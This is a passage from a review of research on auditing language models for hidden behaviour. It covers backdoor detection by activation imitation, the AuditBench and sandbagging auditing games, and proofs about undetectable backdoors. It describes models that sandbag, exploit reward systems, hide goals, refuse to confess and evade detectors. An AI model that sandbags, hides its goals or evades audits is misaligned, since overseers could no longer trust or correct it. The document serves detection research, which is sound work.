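The inspector starts with a public model that is presumably clean, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on a broader set of prompts and looks for disagreement. One of the two scores adds up the difference in direction between the activations at each layer l:

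score(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ suspect, hₗ imitator))

The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point the same way, so perfect imitation gives a score of 0.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. General prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but an inspector could combine such hints to narrow the search for a trigger that would be almost impossible to guess outright.

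Across eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers, prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. The method also detected a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. The inspector didn't need the password to detect this, because ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out by about 13 standard deviations.

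The signal was weaker for behaviour the researchers had not planted. They looked for censorship of Chinese political topics in two publicly released Chinese models. Sensitive prompts scored 5 standard deviations above normal in Qwen2.5 but only 0.85 in DeepSeek, which is too little to stand out. Some difference is also expected whenever two models have learned separately what to refuse.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about their method, though only on the Harry Potter backdoor. They trained the backdoor to evade detection, using six different settings. Its success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the general Harry Potter prompts fell from first place among the 518 groups to between 9th and 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

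That conclusion may be too strong. In one of the six settings, the Harry Potter prompts ranked 31st, so an inspector who read only the top ten groups would have missed them, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That might be enough for a saboteur, although the backdoor also misfired on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which ordinary testing might reveal. Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

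General prompts won't help an inspector find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects. The method's scores also come from the last word of the prompt, so they could miss behaviour that is determined only as the model writes a long answer.

### What the inspector has to supply

All these methods require white-box access, but their other requirements differ.

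| Method | Trusted examples | Clean reference model | Knowledge of what is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yes/no probe | No | No | A question related to the misbehaviour |
| Functional attribution | Yes | No | No |
| Probes with fixed wording | No | Yes | Yes, the passwords |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Ordinary prompts only | Yes | No |

Knowledge of what is hidden is the hardest of these to supply when a model is hiding a goal. Westphal and colleagues could write passwords into prompts and then look for them in the activations. A developer could check for leaks in the same way, but would have no list of known values to search for when looking for a goal. Reducing incidental variation might still help. For example, a developer could keep the wording of a task fixed and change only the signs that the model is being tested, but would have to guess which signs the model notices.

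Trusted examples are easy to find for a planted backdoor, because almost any prompt without the trigger will do. But functional attribution requires the inspector to trust the process behind an answer as well as the answer. When Keenan and colleagues put the trigger into 5% of the trusted images, the AUROC fell from 98% to 93% for the simple average and from almost 100% to 88% for the version that groups images by label. A schemer that behaved well in tests because of its goal could contaminate the entire trusted set.

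The developer could restrict the trusted set to tasks where a goal should make no difference, such as simple arithmetic. More complicated prompts might then look suspicious just because they are unfamiliar, since functional attribution also flags images unlike those the network was trained on.

The argument about flat directions is also weaker for scheming. A backdoor has to leave normal performance unchanged, but Carlsmith's schemers perform well in training *because* of their goal. Changing the parameters behind such a goal could therefore damage normal performance, which would put the goal in steep directions along with everything else the model needs.

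A clean reference model is the requirement developers are most likely to meet, because they can keep earlier versions of their models. An earlier version is clean only if the hidden goal arose later. Haselhorst and colleagues' reference doesn't have to be an ancestor of the suspect, so a developer could instead use a model too weak to scheme. However, they tested only suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters and have no evidence on how well the imitation works for much larger models. As with activation distances, the goal would have to be inactive on ordinary prompts, or the imitator would learn to reproduce it.

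## Auditing games with models trained to keep a behaviour secret

Most of the detectors described so far decide whether a model has a backdoor, or whether an input is activating one. A developer worried about a hidden goal also needs to know what the model would do and when. Auditing games test whether an investigator can find this out. One team prepares models with hidden behaviour, and another investigates them without knowing how they were prepared.

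The behaviour may have no single trigger. A model might flatter every user, become more excitable as a conversation goes on, or favour one country's interests whenever foreign policy comes up. The auditor has to name the behaviour, which is probably harder than detecting it. In the 2022 competition, locating triggers was likewise harder than detecting backdoors.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe a spectrum from a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response to a model that covertly advances someone's interests in whatever way the situation allows. They built models that fall in between and tested auditors who could only send text and read the replies. The auditors found nothing until they knew whom the models favoured, and little even then. A hidden goal would probably lie towards the flexible end of the spectrum.

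### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was to exploit its reward system. But a team can investigate a given model only once, because afterwards the team knows the answer. AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, comes with an AI investigator that can start afresh as often as needed.

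Each of the 14 behaviours has four models. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expect. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an assistant had shown the behaviour.

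Sheshadri and colleagues found that at this stage, models trained on demonstrations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents to about 51%. They then used two training methods to discourage confession. The milder one used conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger one, KTO, also included the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%.

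The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another model checks whether any describes the true behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool, so each tool's success rate is based on 896 investigations.

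This scoring is generous, since the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. It also doesn't test whether the investigator can recognise a harmless model, which is part of a real auditor's job. Every model in the collection has a hidden behaviour and the investigator is told to identify it, so the success rate doesn't show how often the investigator would make a false accusation.

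### What the investigator found

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply from given opening words, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

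For each of the three best tools, an auxiliary model writes up to 100 varied prompts, and the investigator receives all the results together. When the investigator had the same three techniques but had to write the prompts itself, its success rates were between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with ordinary chat.

The best tool's gains came mostly from models trained on documents. It succeeded on these 86.6% of the time after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after KTO. Since each of the four groups has 14 models, its average success rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. On models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

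The best tool may have worked partly by recovering training material. It prompts the target to continue a piece of text outside any conversation, and a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well write another. A goal that arose in ordinary training might not come with such documents. *Pando* (2026), which presents a benchmark of models with hidden decision rules, criticises AuditBench for not limiting the number of questions, because an investigator can often get the hidden information directly from the model. That makes it difficult to measure how much a tool for reading the model's internals adds.

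### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence of the hidden behaviour but did not lead to more correct guesses about it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They found it by giving the tools' outputs to a judge that knew the behaviour and asking whether the outputs contained strong evidence of it.

One cause was that the investigator often left a tool unused. It never called the basic raw-text tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Another was that other tools distracted it. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator asked the target about a third as many questions as usual, and in half of these runs it used those questions to test ideas from the summaries.

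The investigator could misread even clear evidence. Petri's summaries of one model directly described how its enthusiasm grew during conversations, but the investigator took this for sycophancy. For another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features found several about AI governance. The investigator followed these up with questions about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

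Treutlein and colleagues' audit of overt saboteurs had a similar problem. An automated agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. But its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence got lost among thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

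Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Until it does, a tool's score when tested alone may overstate how much it would help an audit.

### Trained not to confess

The AuditBench models learned not to reveal their behaviour in words but, unlike the password-leaking models of Westphal and colleagues, were not trained to defeat tools that read their internals. Even so, on the KTO-trained models, tools that read or alter activations did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse on average than chat alone. Better results would still not have shown that these tools could find a goal in a model that was also trained to make its activations look ordinary.

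The models don't avoid detection strategically either. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) point out in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that the models can keep their secret without recognising an audit, which a capable schemer might need to do. Their experiments suggest that the models' reluctance to confess was shallower than the behaviour it concealed. They took the 14 models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, and trained fresh copies of the underlying Llama model to imitate those models' answers to everyday requests.

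When asked directly about hidden goals, the original models confessed 22% of the time on average, while the imitators averaged 65% at the stage of training when they confessed most. An AI auditor with no list of possible behaviours read three answers from an imitator and named at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the original models. Copies that imitated a harmless model rarely confessed to any of the 14 behaviours, with two exceptions, both at 16.5%. The gains were much smaller for KTO-trained models, which Prasanna and colleagues suspect had lost much of their ability to describe their own behaviour.

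*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave known behaviours to hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single set of additional weights, the adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviours. With this adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time. The paper reports 53% for the next best tool, but the best tool reaches 58.0% in AuditBench's revised results, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point.

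The adapter was also tested on a model with 52 behaviours that all served one hidden objective, exploiting the biases of the reward system. The model described 16 of the behaviours but never the objective. An audit for a hidden goal could fail in the same way, finding many of the goal's effects without identifying the goal.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it, as Wang and colleagues found. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models using seven techniques, tuning the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. The success of tools that read the models' internals still varied greatly between training techniques, and was often lower when the behaviour came from an ordinary stage of training than when researchers added it afterwards.

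*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help in auditing games would also help with behaviour that arose naturally.

### The sandbagging games

Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes games that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Unlike AuditBench, these games included harmless models, so the auditors had to catch the sandbagging models without falsely accusing the harmless ones.

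For the main game, a red team prepared five models and chose five tests, ranging from science questions to hacking exercises. Two of the models underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. A referee could use the password to confirm that these models were able to do better.

A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It could read transcripts, try different prompts, probe activations and compare each model with a small model it knew to be harmless. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% overall probability of sandbagging to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each harmless model.

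| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the small trusted model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly before it could train the models, and two afterwards. In the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. It was right about Oak, but partly for the wrong reason. Its highest estimate for Oak was on a set of reasoning questions, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. (The estimates may also be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded a team for going above 90% or below 50%.)

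The red team designed Cedar's failures to look like those of a genuinely weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. A linear probe for deception gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the blue team didn't trust the probe enough to rely on it, which shows that human auditors can also fail to use good evidence. The probe's task was easier than it would be with some evasive backdoors, because the rules prohibited training models against white-box detectors.

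### Decoys and false alarms

The blue team made most of its mistakes on the harmless models. The red team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits that didn't affect their abilities, to test whether the blue team would mistake them for signs of sandbagging. Baobab's double negatives set off the deception probe. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% on a science test as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half.

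Yew had no planted behaviour. It was a copy of the small model that the blue team used as its trusted reference, with inactive layers added to make it look larger. The team expected more from a model as large as Yew appeared to be, so it interpreted some of Yew's ordinary failures as suspicious.

In a practice game without such decoys, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. The main game had two sandbaggers and three harmless models, so suspecting every model would have given two correct answers out of five, the same as the blue team's final result. Had there been only sandbaggers, that strategy would have scored perfectly. Treating the team's probabilities as detector scores gives an AUROC of 33% before training access and 58% afterwards, though each figure comes from only six pairs of a sandbagger and a harmless model.

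Real models also behave oddly. Even the harmless models in Treutlein and colleagues' audit misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and the auditor noted some warning signs in them.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on Cedar and Oak. The models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that don't sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. This is a real difference, but an auditor with a single model and no harmless models for comparison might not be able to tell whether a rate of 20% indicates sandbagging.

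### What five models can show

A coin toss for each of the five models would get no more than one right about 19% of the time, so the blue team's result in the first phase is weak evidence that it did worse than chance. The result is much stronger evidence that detection was unreliable, because a team with a 90% chance of being right about each model would do this badly only once in about 2,000 games.

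Treutlein and colleagues' auditor classified all five models correctly, but this is less informative than it seems, because an auditor with a 60% chance of being right about each model would get all five right 8% of the time. That figure assumes the five verdicts were independent, which they probably weren't.

A single model, Cedar, is enough to show that a model can underperform on many tests without leaving anything suspicious in its transcripts. It doesn't show how often such models would arise, because the red team was trying to make it hard to catch. Later analysis by people who know the answers also doesn't show that the blue team could have won. Taylor and colleagues found several methods that looked promising after the game, but warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in a blind test.

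AuditBench includes many more investigations, so its averages for its own models are precise. But it has only 14 behaviours, and its main results come from one underlying model. Repeating an investigation 16 times doesn't add behaviours or underlying models.

### Removing a behaviour without detecting it

The blue team's most useful method was to train a model on a single correct demonstration. The team chose a problem that the model struggled with and trained it repeatedly on a stronger model's solution. This made Cedar perform better than the password did. The team didn't have time to try the method on the hacking exercises, but later analysis found that it would have improved Oak's performance on them by about 35 percentage points.

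However, harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. The size of a gain can also be misleading. The password improved Oak's score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so much of its 35-point gain must have had another cause.

A developer who only wants to remove sandbagging doesn't have to distinguish between these causes. They can train every model on a demonstration of each test, and it doesn't matter if a harmless model also improves. Detection is harder here because the developer has to establish why a model improved. Theorists have also studied removal without detection.

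But a developer doesn't learn from removal alone whether the model was sandbagging, which matters for deciding whether to trust it with other work. It is also hard to confirm that nothing remains hidden. In the game, Taylor and colleagues could use the password to get a level of performance to compare against, but a developer investigating a real model would have no password.

The training also has to act on the hidden behaviour. Cedar underperformed on most tests, and training it on one science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Training Oak on other tests barely reduced its underperformance on those exercises. Both models underperformed by default, so the training acted directly on the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, misbehaved only when a trigger appeared, and their backdoors survived safety training. Training could similarly fail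 to remove a hidden goal that affected only situations the developer hadn't thought to include. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well in training to avoid being changed, then go back to sandbagging elsewhere.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training for detection in a different way. They train a suspect model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour, but allow only a small, random share of its trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need less training to show it openly. They measure this with the ratio

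R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of those weights, and e(1) is the same measure after training all of them.

One of their tests used a behaviour that nobody had planted. A publicly available Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, though other researchers needed a large search to find prompts that produce these claims. With 5% of the trainable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for lashing out angrily at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original they were built on, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviours. But the auditor needs a fairly good idea of what to look for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a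 realistic audit.

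## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

When an auditor finds no backdoor, a better tool might still find one, and only a proof can rule this out. But the proofs that cover inspectors with white-box access apply only to certain kinds of model, and most proofs also assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

Proofs show that, for a few kinds of model, no efficient inspection of the model can reveal a backdoor. An inspector who also sees the triggering input can sometimes detect the backdoor. For some simple tasks, an inspector can remove a backdoor without learning whether the model had one.

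### What the secret key does

The running example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hands over an accurate model but keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application the model would reject, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. It could then sell this service to applicants.

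"Undetectable" here means undetectable to someone without the key. Similarly, anyone with the key to an encrypted letter can read it, but to everyone else the full encrypted text looks like random characters. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. There might be a quicker way than trying every key, so the proofs have to assume that some problem has no efficient solution.

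The usual proof is by contradiction. It shows that anyone with an efficient detector for the backdoor could use it to solve the hard problem efficiently. If the problem is hard, no such detector can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to trigger inversion, meta-classifiers, weight statistics and methods nobody has thought of yet.

### Which models the proofs cover

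| Year | What the inspector sees | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Answers only | Any | Secure digital signatures |
| 2022 | Everything | Random Fourier features | Continuous learning with errors is hard |
| 2022 | Everything | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| 2024 | Everything | Any model that its maker obfuscates after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
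| 2026 | Everything | Some deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing for undetectability, but hard lattice problems for the key's value |

The first and broadest result relies on digital signatures, which let one person sign a message in a way that others can check but not forge. Digital signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, any model can be backdoored so that an inspector who sees only its outputs can't find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some of the altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The backdoor can also survive further training by the customer.

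With white-box access, the 2022 proofs cover only two simple kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, which passes the input through a layer of random cosine functions and trains only the weights that combine the results. The proof for this method assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE) is hard. The problem is to tell whether a cloud of points in many dimensions follows an ordinary bell curve in every direction or bunches into evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can see the bands by measuring how far along it each point lies. Without it, the bands are hard to find because the cloud looks ordinary from almost every direction, and there are far too many directions to try. An efficient solution to CLWE would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe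 to be hard.

The other white-box result covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It assumes that sparse principal component analysis is computationally hard. The task is to spot a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables, which is at least as hard as finding a group of mutual acquaintances that someone has hidden in a large random social network.

In both cases, the inspector can examine the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method and interferes only with the random numbers. To prevent this, the customer could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together. The customer would also need proof that the company had used them, and producing that proof takes much more computation than the training. This remedy also works only if the customer knows which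 training method to ask for.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) emphasises how narrow the white-box results are. They apply to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas most networks in use have several layers, all trained. The competition's digit networks also had several trained layers, so these proofs don't conflict with the detectors' perfect scores on them.

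### Undetectable but not always useful

A backdoor key is valuable only if it lets its owner do something that outsiders can't. Clean networks also make mistakes on some slightly altered inputs, and outsiders can search for such inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, for random Fourier features, an outsider can efficiently find better alterations than the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power even though it is undetectable.

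Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must be fixed and random, and must compress n input numbers into m outputs. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The key only makes the network treat different inputs as almost identical. This is less power than the loan company has to choose the answer, but it could still cause a system to miss something it should notice.

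If a network's first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks is about √(m/n). The key holder's advantage over outsiders is roughly 2^(n/m) / √(nm), reduced by any distortion in the later layers. For example, if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the distance is 0.1 and the advantage is around 2⁹⁰, ignoring that distortion, constants and logarithmic factors. A distance of 0.1 would limit any detector to an AUROC of 59.5%. More compression therefore makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that an efficient test can get close to the detection limit, so the backdoor is still slightly detectable.

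The trainer could also use the same key honestly, to prove that they trained the model, because only the trainer can produce a pair of inputs that the network confuses so badly.

### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extends the white-box result to any training method, provided the model's maker obfuscates the trained network before releasing it. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. A company might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

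The proof needs a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of similar size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient method should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have shown how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, but the methods are still far too slow for practical use.

The theorem compares obfuscated networks with and without a backdoor, so a customer who insists on receiving the network as it came out of training could reject both. For language models, the result also requires a way to hide information in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as "purely theoretical".

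### Testing a small implementation

The backdoor for random Fourier features is easier to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main backdoored model took 64 input numbers and had 1,200 random features. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The real key changed 87% of the model's predictions, while a random key changed 49%, about what chance would give. With a different setting, the real key changed more than 99%.

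Collins and colleagues compared the backdoored model with a clean one using six statistical tests. Three checked whether the random weights followed a bell curve and whether the whole weight matrix had any unusually strong directions. The other three compared the models' outputs. None showed a significant difference at the usual 5% level. They then repeated one weight test and one output test at ten settings, with up to 128 inputs, and again found no significant difference.

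This is much weaker evidence than the proof, since it covers only six detectors. It is also unclear how well these tests catch backdoors. As a check, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean models and found no differences either. This shows that the tests didn't raise false alarms, but not that they would have noticed a backdoor. To show that, the researchers would have needed a model with a backdoor that the tests ought to catch.

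CLWE becomes hard as the number of dimensions grows, and Collins and colleagues say the sizes they used shouldn't be considered cryptographically meaningful. Their tests didn't search for the secret direction, so an inspector who did might have found it.

They also mention a way to catch the key holder without inspecting the model. The key holder triggers the backdoor by making the same change to every input, so repeated use might leave a pattern in the customer's records. The proofs cover only inspection of the model, and an inspector who also sees the inputs has more evidence.

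### A game with the triggering input

Christiano and colleagues studied this second situation with the game described earlier: the attacker picks an original model f, chance picks the trigger x*, the attacker picks a backdoored model f*, and the defender has to say which of the two models has arrived. Both models answer 0 or 1 and belong to an agreed class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The attacker also chooses the distribution D that the trigger and all other random inputs come from. The backdoored model must disagree with the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall:

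Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

where x is a random input from D. The defender can read the whole model and run it on as many other random inputs as time allows. The defender's confidence is the probability of answering correctly. Each model is equally likely to arrive, so guessing gives 50%.

The password example showed why the original model must come before the trigger. The trigger also has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8. Honestly trained digit networks would disagree about this image, so the answer "8" would be almost no evidence of a backdoor. A random trigger would usually be a clear digit, and if a network misread it, the defender would have a reason to be suspicious.

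How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is, and the standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of labels. For example, the class of all rules that answer 1 for numbers above some cut-off and 0 for the rest has VC dimension 1. Such rules can give a single number either label, but for two numbers, no cut-off gives a 1 to the smaller and a 0 to the larger.

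For a defender with unlimited computing time, Christiano and colleagues prove that

highest achievable confidence = max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε) )

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". A flexible class helps the attacker because changing one answer can produce a model that looks as natural as the original.

### Relearning and voting

To test whether an input is a trigger, the defender predicts the suspect model's output on it from the model's outputs on other inputs. The defender records the suspect's outputs on a random sample of inputs, trains a fresh model on that data and runs the fresh model on the input being tested. If a backdoor caused the suspect's output, the fresh model probably won't reproduce it, because the sample is unlikely to include any input the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and concludes that the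 input is a trigger if most of the fresh models' outputs differ from the suspect's.

The sample can't be too small or too large. With about m examples and a VC dimension of d, the best learning method mispredicts a random input with probability at most d/m, so a larger sample lowers this bound. But a larger sample is more likely to include inputs on which the backdoor has changed the answer, and the fresh model could then learn the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps the chance that a sample includes any such input to at most one in five.

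Contaminated samples occur independently, so the chance that they change the result of the vote falls exponentially with the number of votes. Voting doesn't help if the input is hard to predict, because all the fresh models may make the same mistake. This leaves a main error term of 3d/m. Its values for a VC dimension of 1,000 are as follows, alongside the error rate that the proof shows an attacker can force on any defender.

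| ε | Examples per sample (m) | Main error term (3d/m) | Error an attacker can force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 150% | 5% |
| 10⁻³ | 200 | 1,500% | 50% |

At 10⁻⁴, the guarantee is useless, since guessing is wrong only 50% of the time. A better defence might still exist there, because the attacker is guaranteed to force only a 5% error rate. At 10⁻³, no defence does noticeably better than guessing.

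Rarer backdoors are easier to catch. A backdoor that changes one answer in a million leaves most samples clean, so the fresh models learn the original behaviour.

The defense requires a lot of computation even in the first row. With 2,000 votes, contaminated samples add only about 0.002 percentage points to the error, but the defender has to run the suspect model on 400 million inputs to judge a single input. Neural networks also tend to be much more flexible than this example. The competition's digit networks had about 200,000 parameters, and a network's VC dimension can be at least as large as its number of parameters. With a VC dimension of 200,000, a main error term of 1.5% would require a backdoor that changed no more than one answer in 200 million.

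Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require learning from scratch. The defender picks a random model from the class, favouring models that behave like the suspect, and checks whether the two agree on the input. The proven error is larger by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one such model. Christiano and colleagues hope that approximate versions will need less computation and might also reveal strange behaviour already present in the original model.

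### When computing time is limited

The learning method behind the theorem takes exponential time, so it isn't practical for large problems. If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, which makes the defence efficient. Some classes are easy to defend even though no efficient algorithm can learn them, but the examples for which Christiano and colleagues could prove this are artificial.

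Christiano and colleagues prove that, for the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and it is polynomial-size if its number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits. This class is very general because its circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a given length.

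The difficulty comes entirely from limited computing time. In the proof, the backdoored circuit differs from the original only on the trigger, so with 100 input bits ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even if the VC dimension were a million, the main error term of the relearning defence would be only about 10⁻²³. A defender with unlimited time would almost never be wrong, while an efficient one would do about as well as random guessing. A defender who had the secret key that the attacker used to build the circuit could also recognise the trigger easily.

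### A quick defence for decision trees

Decision trees are a class for which the defender doesn't need to relearn anything. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about its input, with each answer leading to another question, until it reaches a leaf that gives the final answer. Suppose the input is a string of random bits and each question asks about a bit that the tree hasn't yet looked at. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth k, meaning after k questions, with probability 2⁻ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the probability of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is therefore at most

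1,000 × 2⁻³⁰ ≈ 0.00000093

which is less than one in a million. The defender runs the tree on the input, counts the questions and treats a leaf at depth 30 or more as a sign of a backdoor.

A trigger would end up so deep because the original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees. If the leaves are at depths a and b, an input must match the trigger on at most a + b bits to reach both, so these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. This share can't exceed ε, so if ε is below 10⁻¹⁸, or about 2⁻⁶⁰, then a + b must be at least 60. The attacker chose the original tree before the random trigger was known, so a is almost certainly below 30. Then b must be above 30, which is deep enough to reveal the backdoor.

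Less extreme settings also work. For 99% confidence with 1,000 leaves, the defender can use a cut-off of 17 questions, and ε must be below 10⁻¹⁰. Relearning would work against backdoors that change more answers than this, but the depth check takes no longer than running the tree once. The proof requires every input to be equally likely.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the model arrived at its answer. They would like to find similar defences for other classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows that the obvious approach, looking for rare combinations of signals inside the model, can fail. In his example, a formula and its backdoored version differ on just one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so no single gate looks unusual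 when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the backdoor, because the new form contains a part that almost never switches on. With 30 input bits, that part switches on about once in 500 million random inputs. A mechanistic defence might therefore have to rewrite a model before examining it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Another option is to remove any backdoor without checking for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a simple method that runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input. An attacker who knew how much the copies would vary could respond with a larger change.

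In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found methods without this weakness for certain tasks. They compare these methods to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

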